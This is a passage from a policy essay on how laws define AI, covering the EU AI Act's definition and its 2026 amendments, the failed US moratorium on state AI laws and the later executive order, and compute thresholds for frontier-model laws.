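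The Commission and the OECD don't mean quite the same thing by "infers". To the OECD, a system infers how to generate outputs when it uses a model and algorithms to compute an output from an input. The OECD counts rules among the possible inputs, so a calculator that works out what a benefit claimant is owed comes close to inferring. The Commission takes "infers how to" to refer mainly to the building of the system, when developers use machine learning or a logic- or knowledge-based approach. That excludes far more ordinary software. It also means that most cases again depend on the techniques used to build the system, a criterion Parliament had removed from the definition.

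The Commission then describes four kinds of system that may fall outside:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation. One example is a machine learning model that speeds up the cloud calculations in a weather forecast, and another predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of sales by region.
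- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The example is a chess program of the kind that beat Kasparov.
- Simple prediction systems, such as one that always forecasts the historical average price of a share.

The examples in the Commission's guidelines are helpful individually but hard to reconcile with the general statements. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based approaches that make a system AI, but excludes a chess program that works by search. It calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The weather and satellite models learn from data, which is the central case of inference, but the Commission excludes them because they only make an established calculation more efficient.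 *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples and argues that the guidelines magnified the contradictions in recital 12.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a good test of the exclusions because it is simple, old and common in decisions about people. It multiplies each of a few facts about a person by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

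Suppose a bank's model starts from −2, adds 0.8 for each missed payment and subtracts 0.5 for every €10,000 of income. An applicant who earns €20,000 and has missed three payments scores −2 + 2.4 − 1 = −0.6, which the model converts into a 35% chance of default. With no missed payments, the same applicant would score −3, which gives a chance of about 5%. The bank's staff choose which facts to include, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that make the records of past borrowers as probable as possible.

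This model seems to satisfy Article 3(1). It runs on a machine, produces a prediction that nobody specified, and affects who gets a loan. Its weights come from data, so its rules do not come solely from people. It learns from past cases with known outcomes, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning, one of the kinds of machine learning it covers.

The guidelines nevertheless exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Taken literally, this excludes the tools that make regression faster and leaves open whether regression itself is excluded. The sentence also confuses a model with a method, since logistic regression is a statistical model that people fit using an optimisation method. Many readers took the sentence to exclude regression itself. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025)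 wrote in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had left out systems based on logistic regression, as banks in particular had asked.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, disagreed in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that regression falls outside the definition only when it serves to improve optimisation. The guidelines distinguish adjusting a system's computing performance from adjusting its "decision making models", and a regression that helps decide who gets welfare benefits belongs in the second category. This reading fits the Act better, and it fits the Commission's own examples, which are about weather and satellites, not people. But a bank could also appeal to the exclusion for simple prediction systems, and the guidelines don't settle whether a regression with twenty variables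 is simple.

The ICCL also attacked the reasons for the exclusions. The Commission suggests that long-established use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing. But banks have scored credit with regression for decades, and the method's age does not help an applicant who is wrongly refused. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match. Applied literally, this would mean that the law does not cover a neural network that predicts defaults no better than an average, but does cover an accurate one. The Commission probably had only trivial baselines in mind, but when it adopted the guidelines in July, it kept the wording that the ICCL had criticised.

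A simple model can do the same harm as a complex one. If two banks train on the same biased records, one using logistic regression and the other a neural network, both may reject the same applicant, but the Act might protect that applicant only at the second bank. A regression is far less opaque than a large neural network, which is some reason to treat the two differently. But the Act's high-risk duties also cover the quality of the training data, which is where this harm begins.

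In March 2022, some people wanted the Act to cover only "complex" machine learning. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, warned in a *Wired* essay that month that this could leave important systems without oversight, according to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*. She also worried that too broad a definition might "push companies and governments to use the second-best system". An exemption for simple models could have the same effect. A bank choosing between an exempt regression and a better model that carries legal duties has a reason to keep the regression, even if the better model would refuse fewer good applicants.

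Whether a system counts as AI may matter less for some years, because existing high-risk systems are mostly exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes their design. A bank's old scoring model, for example, has some protection even if it is AI.

### Requests and results

Business groups mostly wanted a narrower scope. The Big Data Value Association, an industry body, complained in 2021 that the definition would take in the simplest search and sorting algorithms, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU asked for a narrower one. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, thought that even the Council's 2022 text left the high-risk categories too wide. On the other side, the consumer federation BEUC wanted protections that went well beyond the high-risk list. These are the main requests beside the texts that followed:

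| Who asked | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Keep ordinary automated processes out | Recital 12 excludes rules that only people define |
| Italy | Include AI built in hardware | "Machine-based system" replaced "software" |
| Big Data Value Association | Keep simple search and sorting out | The search and statistics group went, and the guidelines exclude basic data processing |
| BEUC | Protect consumers beyond the high-risk list | High-risk uses still carry most of the duties |
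| Joanna Bryson | Do not limit the Act to "complex" machine learning | Article 3(1) has no such limit, but the guidelines exclude simple prediction |
| Banks | Leave logistic regression out | Article 3(1) does not, and the guidelines are ambiguous |
| BusinessEurope | Narrow the high-risk categories | Amendments of 2026 narrowed one of them |

Some of these matches are weak evidence of influence. Italy got what it wanted on hardware, but "machine-based" had been the OECD's phrase since 2019, and Parliament would have adopted it even if Italy had not complained. There is better evidence that the governments' wish to exclude traditional software had an effect, because Slovenia said it had drafted its compromise from their written comments. That evidence is weaker for Ireland alone, which was one of eighteen governments.

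It is unclear how much the banks influenced the Commission's wording. Bertuzzi's report shows that they made their request before the Commission acted, and the wording gave them at least part of what they asked for. But according to Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it*, a 2024 consultation had invited everyone to suggest simple software to exclude. Officials might also have thought of regression on their own, since it is the standard example of a simple predictive model.

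### General-purpose AI

The most consequential lobbying was over general-purpose AI, software that can do many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. This software fit the Act poorly from the start because the high-risk duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", and a general-purpose system has no single one.

Under Slovenia's 2021 draft, a general-purpose AI system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The Council reversed this in 2022. Its text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, and left the details to a later legal act. BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". OpenAI had made a similar case to EU officials in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use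 it in high-risk ways.

After ChatGPT's release, Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models that others adapt. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these developers instead of binding rules. The final Act has a separate chapter with binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and extra duties for providers of the most powerful models, which it identifies partly by a compute threshold. Providers can use codes of practice to show that they comply.

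OpenAI and BusinessEurope could point out that the Act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because somebody might misuse it, but the Act still regulates such models. The three governments got codes, but the codes help companies meet legal duties and do not replace them. Since each side got part of what it wanted, it is hard to tell from the outcome alone who had the most influence.

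The new chapter applies to models, such as the language model that generates ChatGPT's answers, while Article 3(1) defines systems, such as ChatGPT itself. So the long argument over "infers" had little bearing on the rules for the companies that train the most capable models.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply with the Act were late. Parliament approved the negotiated text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It came into force in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

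The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act but did not change its definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Omnibus did change which AI systems carry heavy duties, largely by redefining "safety component". AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products can be classed as high-risk, and legislators thought the old definition of the term covered too much. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

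In a lift, for example, a program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be in the category, while one that decides which car answers a call would normally be outside it because it is there for convenience. But an AI system whose failure would endanger people counts whatever its maker intended, so a badly placed convenience feature could still be included. The amendments also moved AI in machinery mostly under the separate EU rules for machines.

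Another change applied to all systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1), including those that are not high-risk. Since February 2025, providers and users of these systems had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. This made meeting the definition less burdensome for the many companies with no systems on the high-risk list.

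*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the new dates. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028. High-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply in some cases. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and were not delayed.

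The same amendments added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. The harm came from image generators and the ban applies to them, so the first two questions of the test have the same answer in this case.

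### Chatbots and credit scores

Alarm about chatbots seems to have had little effect on the rules for other systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had the high-risk list, which mostly addressed dangers from predictive models that rank, score or identify people, and the rules for those uses remained after ChatGPT's release. The definition's wording did change while chatbots were in the news, but the first draft had included "content", the Council had already dropped "human-defined", and "infers" made the definition narrower.

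In its 2022 text, the Council cited dangers shown for purpose-built systems, such as discrimination in hiring, as a reason to put duties on general-purpose ones. The two are connected, because an employer can use a language model to rank job applicants, and the model may well have learned prejudices from its training text. But the connection is weak for people who use the same model to write emails. Negotiators eventually gave general-purpose models their own duties, which is roughly what narrower terms would have produced from the start.

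The drafts also help answer the last question, whether a narrower word would have changed the decision. Limiting the Act to "machine learning" would have excluded expert systems but left the rules for chatbots and face recognition as they are. A law on automated decisions would have made more difference, because it would have covered the benefit calculator and the bank's regression whether or not they infer. Adams and colleagues note that American definitions based on automated decisions needed no rewriting after ChatGPT, while those based on capability did.

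The Commission's proposal came closer to that result than the final Act, because its long list of techniques would have covered nearly all programs for scoring people. Each later narrowing was sensibly meant to spare ordinary software, but the duties already depended on use, so a sales spreadsheet would have faced almost none of them. The makers and users of simple programs that help decide about loans, jobs and benefits had the most to gain from a narrower definition of AI.

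## The US fight over federal limits on state AI laws

The European Union wrote one law for 27 countries, but in the United States, cities and states have done most of the regulating. Since 2025 the argument has been about whether the federal government should stop them. The trouble over definitions began earlier, in New York City, where the City Council voted in 2017 to create a task force on "automated decision systems". The term meant software that city agencies use to make or guide decisions, such as which school a pupil attends.

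The task force worked from 2018 to 2019 and, as O'Shaughnessy recounts, soon got stuck on which systems it was supposed to examine. One city agency told a hearing that the definition was so broad it might include spreadsheet formulas. Over eighteen months, the members went from asking how the city used automated decision systems to asking which systems needed oversight. Their November 2019 report recommended a central office to oversee them, and the mayor created the post of algorithms officer. The city still had no public list of the systems it was using.

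The agency was right about the spreadsheets, but simple formulas can do serious harm. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, British regulators calculated pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data, using statistical methods that were decades old. Senior officials resigned after an outcry over the results. A definition of AI that excludes simple calculations would miss cases like this, but one that includes them all would also cover routine arithmetic, such as adding up an expenses claim.

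### Defining software by what it decides

Drafters in Congress got around this by defining the software broadly and limiting the decisions the law covered.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have made companies check their systems for bias, defined an automated decision system as a computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a person make one. It mentioned machine learning and statistics only as examples of what such a process might be based on. Ben Winters, who wrote about the bill in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, traces it to specific scandals, including an Amazon algorithm that produced discriminatory results and face recognition programs that did badly on Black faces. These were predictive models, which the bill covered, so nobody had to use the harms of one technology to justify regulating another.

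The 2022 version of the bill widened the definition to any system that uses computation, if the result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on it, accepts that this covers spreadsheets and thinks it should, because people use spreadsheets to make important decisions. Other clauses limited the bill's duties to "critical decisions" about things like jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, and only to companies above a certain size.

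Congress never passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which its sponsors reintroduced as recently as June 2025, but its approach spread to the states. In September 2025, California's privacy agency finished a rule on "automated decisionmaking technology", which covers software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can say that a person made the decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The rule leaves out calculators and spreadsheets as long as they do not replace human decision-making. For example, it covers a spreadsheet that ranks would-be tenants if the letting agent simply gives the flat to the top name, but not if the agent weighs the ranking against the applicants' references.

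### A wide definition with the limits removed

In May 2025 the same kind of definition appeared in a bill with the opposite purpose. Section 43201(c) of the House of Representatives' budget bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) includes the full text.

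The clause defined an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, "statistical modeling, data analytics" or AI. The process had to issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that served to "materially influence or replace human decision making". The bank's logistic regression meets this definition, although European lawyers could not classify it with any confidence.

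The moratorium's definition was nearly as broad as the Algorithmic Accountability Act's, but it lacked the Act's limits on size and on the kind of decision. A broad definition of the software does little damage in a law that imposes duties if other clauses confine those duties to important cases, but in a law that forbids regulation, every widening cancels more state law. David Brody similarly argued in Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that "automated decision system" was so broad that the clause's other terms hardly mattered.

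The definition of AI mattered for image generators, which produce pictures rather than scores and so had to qualify as AI for the clause to cover them. The clause borrowed its definition from a 2020 statute that follows the OECD's 2019 wording, "predictions, recommendations or decisions". O'Shaughnessy had pointed out in 2022 that this wording arguably omits systems that generate content. A court would probably have included them anyway. Still, the clause's definitions fitted a credit score better than a deepfake, which most people in 2025 would not have expected from a law about AI.

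### Which state laws it could have cancelled

The moratorium would have reached a state law if the law concerned a covered system, limited that system, and fell under no exception. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) applies these criteria to a series of state laws. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that criticised the moratorium. The table gives Haykel's verdicts for four laws and adds an insurance law that Texas passed in 2025.

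| Subject | State law | What it does | Would the moratorium have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Illinois HB 3773 | Bars employers from using AI that discriminates, and makes them tell staff when they use AI | Likely |
| Privacy | Texas Data Privacy and Security Act | Lets people opt out of automated profiling that feeds important decisions | Possibly |
| Child safety | New York SAFE for Kids Act | Restricts addictive feeds for minors | Possibly |
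| Deepfakes | Tennessee ELVIS Act | Bars unauthorised AI imitation of a person's voice or likeness | Possibly |
| Insurance | Texas SB 815 | Bars reviewers of medical claims from using an automated decision system to refuse care | Likely, since it restricts such systems by name |

The clause could reach even the Texas privacy law, which was written to cover personal data, not AI. A program that scores people from their data is an automated decision system under the clause, and a right to opt out of the scoring limits the program's use. In the IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, said the clause would probably also block his provisions on profiling, although they never mention "artificial intelligence". Elkins thought it silly to define AI for this purpose, because the methods companies use to profile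 consumers range continuously from regression to neural networks.

The House bill's definition of AI included social media feeds because they recommend posts. According to Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025), the definition covered nearly every content moderation system ever created, so Republicans were endangering state child-safety laws that they themselves favoured.

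It was less clear whether the federal limits would have blocked deepfake laws. Haykel thought a court might find that a law on fake political advertisements regulates what AI produces, not the AI itself. Tennessee could have argued that it had only closed a gap in an old law on the use of people's likenesses. The House text also exempted provisions with criminal penalties, so part of a Virginia law on synthetic media would have survived, but not the victim's right to sue. State rules for the government's own use of AI would mostly have survived, because they have little to do with interstate commerce.

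### The dispute over the exceptions

Supporters said that ordinary law would survive because the clause exempted requirements in a "generally applicable law" that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that favoured federal limits, called this exception crucial in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* and thought that a general ban on deceiving consumers, for instance, could still apply to AI. In *Protecting Consumers from AI Harms*, the National Fair Housing Alliance interpreted the same clause as blocking general laws that affect AI only incidentally. It feared that a state could no longer use its anti-discrimination law against a lender with a computerised system.

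The Alliance had reason to worry about the wording. The House text joined its three conditions for sparing a law with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. Its main purpose and effect had to be to clear obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption, it could impose no special requirements on AI, and any fee it charged had to be reasonable. The exemption for general laws was part of the second condition, so it did not excuse them from the first. Read literally, the text would therefore not spare an anti-discrimination law, since the main purpose of such a law is not to clear obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption.

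R Street treated the conditions as separate exemptions, which is probably what the drafters intended, and a judge might also have decided that a general law does not "regulate" AI. But a state would have had to go to court to find out. The comparison with other systems was also weak, because the definition covered almost every program that scores people and left few others to compare.

### The Senate vote

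The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, which took up about two of the bill's more than 1,000 pages. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there.

On 3 June, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators released a letter against the moratorium. Two days later the Senate's Commerce Committee published a version that would instead let states keep their AI laws but deny federal broadband money to those that regulated AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state is home to much of the music industry, negotiated a compromise with the moratorium's main champion, Ted Cruz. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided they did not put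 an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole moratorium. On 1 July the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once it was clear that it would fail. Even so, the breadth of the clause probably did it more harm than good. A moratorium confined to the design of large AI models would not have threatened musicians, parents' groups or privacy laws, and Blackburn would have had less reason to lead the revolt. The failed compromise makes this less certain, because it had exceptions for these subjects and still collapsed over whether the "undue burden" condition would cancel them.

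### How the states got to 1,000 AI bills

The argument for the moratorium usually began with the number of state AI bills. Two days before the House committee released the moratorium's text, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* that states had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, and warned that the resulting patchwork of laws could undermine American innovation.

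MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for its clients, counted 1,136 "AI-related" bills introduced by 21 November 2025 in its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives 1,208 for the full year. The firm says it defines "AI-related" broadly, combining the interests of many different clients. Its count includes bills on driverless cars and face recognition, as well as bills to set up study committees, fund AI education, attract AI companies and protect AI from regulation. New York often introduces the same bill in both chambers, and the count includes both copies.

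Of those 1,136 bills, 136 had become law. MultiState found that 65 of these laws dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. Another 19 applied only to public bodies, and 26 contained no mandates, such as a Connecticut law allowing tests of driverless vehicles. The remaining 26 imposed mandates on private companies that build or use AI, including one that requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a human being.

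Others sorted the bills before they passed:

- Steven Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, judged that about 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. That leaves roughly 60 out of 1,000. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that more than 40 a year mattered for the development of frontier models.
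- Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies directly or indirectly. They also sorted 980 of the 1,033 bills counted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, and found that 295 set obligations for industry and 685 did not.
- Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, looked at laws instead of bills. Of 276 that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, 33 regulated developers or deployers, and those came from only 12 states.

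Critics can also understate how much states were trying to regulate. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills, identified 3,124 that were clearly about AI, and had a language model classify them, with people checking its work. They found that 61.7% were regulatory, while a quarter only set up studies, reports or task forces. Their figure is about double the 30% that Gluck and colleagues found, probably in large part because it includes bills such as deepfake bans, which regulate somebody without putting any duty on an AI company. Much of what states tried to regulate was the conduct of their own residents and agencies.

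The description of the bills changed as people repeated the number. MultiState calls them "AI-related" bills. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) called them "AI regulatory bills" and said the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 of them. The leaked draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws said the bills threatened to undermine innovation, according to Commersant's *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*. The final order omitted the number. But on the day of the signing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that "over 1,000 different AI bills" were creating a patchwork of rules, although bills create no rules until they become law. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, said at the ceremony that more than 1,000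 bills to regulate AI were moving through state legislatures, as FedScoop reported. By spring 2026 he was citing 1,200.

The administration had access to a better figure. Dean Ball, then an official in the White House science office, said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

Supporters of the moratorium used a broad count of state AI bills to argue for a policy that the count did not support. The count may not have decided anything, since the Senate heard the number for weeks and still voted the moratorium down. The executive order did not cite the number. It objected that fifty states make fifty sets of rules, and that objection would be the same with 26 laws or 1,000. An accurate count would have weakened the case for suspending all state AI laws at once, but it would have done little to the case for a single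 federal standard for AI developers, which does not depend on the number of bills.

### The case against a patchwork

Suppose a ten-person company sells a chatbot that offers emotional support. In Utah it must tell users that the chatbot isn't human, label any advertising and not sell their health information. In Illinois the same product is probably illegal, because therapy there has to come from a licensed professional. Nevada forbids companies from offering AI as mental healthcare. In New York, whether the chatbot counts as an "AI companion" may depend on whether it remembers earlier conversations and asks emotional questions without prompting, while in Maine it is enough that the software simulates human conversation. Gluck and colleagues found that, of the terms they compared, states disagreed most about the definition of a chatbot.

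A large company can pay lawyers to work through fifty sets of state rules. A small company faces much the same cost with far less revenue to cover it, so the rules can end up protecting the large firms that legislators most distrust. Companies also have to spend money tracking bills and planning for the chance that they pass, even when the bills fail.

The problem is worse for developers who train the underlying models. A chatbot company can leave Illinois, but a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. If one large state regulates how models are built, every user in the country gets a model built to that state's rules, including people who had no vote there. The executive order includes this complaint about states regulating beyond their borders (Federal Register, 2025). Haykel opposed the moratorium but agreed that federal rules could spare start-ups high compliance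 costs, reduce legal uncertainty and help American companies compete abroad.

These are good reasons for a national standard, and Thierer (2025) asked Congress for one in testimony that September, but the moratorium would have suspended the state rules without providing one. The argument is also strong for only some of the things called AI. It fits general-purpose models, which developers sell everywhere in one form, but it is weak for AI used in health insurance and therapy, because states already license insurers and therapists, and a human therapist faces much the same patchwork of state rules.

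The Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew a similar line. It thought that the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, and that pre-empting (overriding) state law across the whole field was probably unnecessary for now. It thought no single state was about to set national policy, because other states had declined to copy Colorado's law, the only sweeping one. It also noted that national security risks were an obvious place for Congress to start.

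### An order that does not define AI

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. Because a president cannot cancel state laws this way, the order works indirectly. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, told the Secretary of Commerce to list "onerous" state AI laws, and directed two regulators to look for federal rules that might override them. States with laws on the list would lose the federal broadband money they have left over for purposes other than building networks.

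The order does not define AI, so the Secretary can decide whether a privacy law with a clause on profiling belongs on the list. The omission would be a serious fault in a statute, because courts would have to supply the meaning. The order does exclude some subjects from the pre-emption law it asks officials to draft, including child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The issue of child safety had helped defeat the moratorium five months earlier.

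Withholding broadband money is an odd way to discourage state AI laws. The order's rationale is that AI applications rely on fast networks and that inconsistent state rules threaten both. But broadband doesn't depend on AI in return. A rural house needs a connection whether or not its state regulates hiring software, and a state that loses the money will have worse broadband, which isn't the technology it regulated. The Senate committee's version of the moratorium also used broadband money this way, probably because Washington had that money to withhold.

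The White House also used an image generator's embarrassing output to argue against a state law on AI systems that score people. Its fact sheet quotes Trump saying that states were trying to put "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into AI models, and asking, "Remember Black George Washington?" This refers to pictures that Google's Gemini generated in February 2024, which no state law had required. The only state law that the order mentions is Colorado's, which the governor signed three months after the pictures appeared and which covered systems that help make decisions about things like jobs and loans.

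The order itself contains a more serious objection to the Colorado law, that it could make models give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender that must approve them at equal rates will sometimes have to ignore its best prediction. But the Act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and did not set equal approval rates. People have long made this objection to discrimination law, and it applies to regression models as much as to chatbots.

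### The bills of 2026 and Colorado's second law

The White House published its own framework for a federal law in March 2026. Blackburn wrote a rival bill that would let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which opens with rules for frontier models.

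By then, Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April with unprecedented hacking abilities, had turned the administration's attention to national security risks it had spent months dismissing, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Bullock calls the House draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would pre-empt state AI laws very widely. The bargain is uneven, as it was in the moratorium, because Congress would regulate frontier models and in exchange override state laws on many other kinds of AI. Pre-empting only state rules on frontier models, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, would match the federal duties much more closely.

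In a law journal study of the 2025 moratorium, Hung (2026) argues that Congress should not block state AI laws at all. Drawing on the history of telecommunications, driverless cars and data privacy, Hung prefers a division of labour in which states experiment and respond to local problems.

Colorado rewrote the law that had provoked much of this fight. Its 2024 Act covered "high-risk" AI systems and took its definition of AI from the OECD's revised text. A company could therefore try to escape the Act by arguing that its program was not AI, as a European bank might with its regression model. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the Act, asked legislators to rework it. According to Hayden, a special session in 2025 could agree only to delay it until 30 June 2026. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB26-189, which uses the term "automated decision-making technology" in place of "AI".

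A term like that shifts the argument away from whether a program is intelligent and toward how much of the decision it makes, as in California's rule. The new name would not have protected Colorado from the 2025 moratorium, which listed automated decision systems alongside AI. It might help against a federal law that pre-empted only state rules on "artificial intelligence". A company trying to avoid Colorado's law would then have to argue that its software was AI.

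## Laws for frontier models and superintelligence

Colorado dropped the term "AI" so that it could regulate a kind of decision. Other lawmakers have replaced it with a narrower term, "frontier models", because they worry about what the most capable general-purpose models could do. Most define these models by the amount of computation used in training. Fitting a bank's regression takes a minute fraction of that amount, so whether the regression counts as AI makes no difference under these laws.

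### Counting the arithmetic

Training a language model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off for the number of these operations, and developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties. Most American laws set the cut-off at 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Developers can estimate the total before they start. In the simplest kind of model, every piece of text passes through all the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model processes the text, and about four more while the training procedure works out how to adjust it. That gives a rule of thumb:

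operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Suppose one company trains Model A, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. A second company builds Model B to the same design, but finds that a sixth of the text is duplicated or useless and trains on the other 15 trillion tokens. If the second company has judged the text correctly, the two models are equally capable. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

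| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 18 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 1.08 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Cost of computing | $150 million | $125 million |
| Over the American line of 10^26? | Yes | No |
| Over the EU's line of 10^25? | Yes | Yes |

Under a 10^26 rule, Model A's developer has to comply and Model B's does not, although the two models have the same dangerous capabilities. Model B's developer is exempt because it spent its money better. The exemption may not last, since California's law also counts later training. If the developer spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

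The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think tank commentary from August 2026, lists other ways to get a capable model with less training compute. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training compute is also a poor guide to the capability of reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question.

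Still, engineers can count operations, so it is much harder for a company to dispute that it has passed 10^26 than for a European bank to dispute that its regression "infers".

### One executive order and three state laws

The Biden administration was the first to use the 10^26 threshold, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above the threshold and to share the results of safety tests. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genes and proteins, because a much smaller model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, exceeded the lower threshold, having taken about 10^24 operations to train.

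No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, and the first to do so was Grok 3 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a month after President Trump revoked the order. It would therefore be fairer to call the order early than to call it outdated almost as soon as it took effect, as Luccioni and LaCroix do. Companies also had to report training that was planned or under way, so the rule had some effect, but it never applied to a general-purpose model that the public could use.

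The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to a figure that Luccioni and LaCroix cite, so a tenfold gap equals about twenty months of growth.

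| Measure | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, which a developer can rebut | None | Duties began August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a training cost over $100 million | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
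| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have imposed the strictest requirements on developers, who would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected to how the bill defined the models it covered, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system was making important decisions about people.

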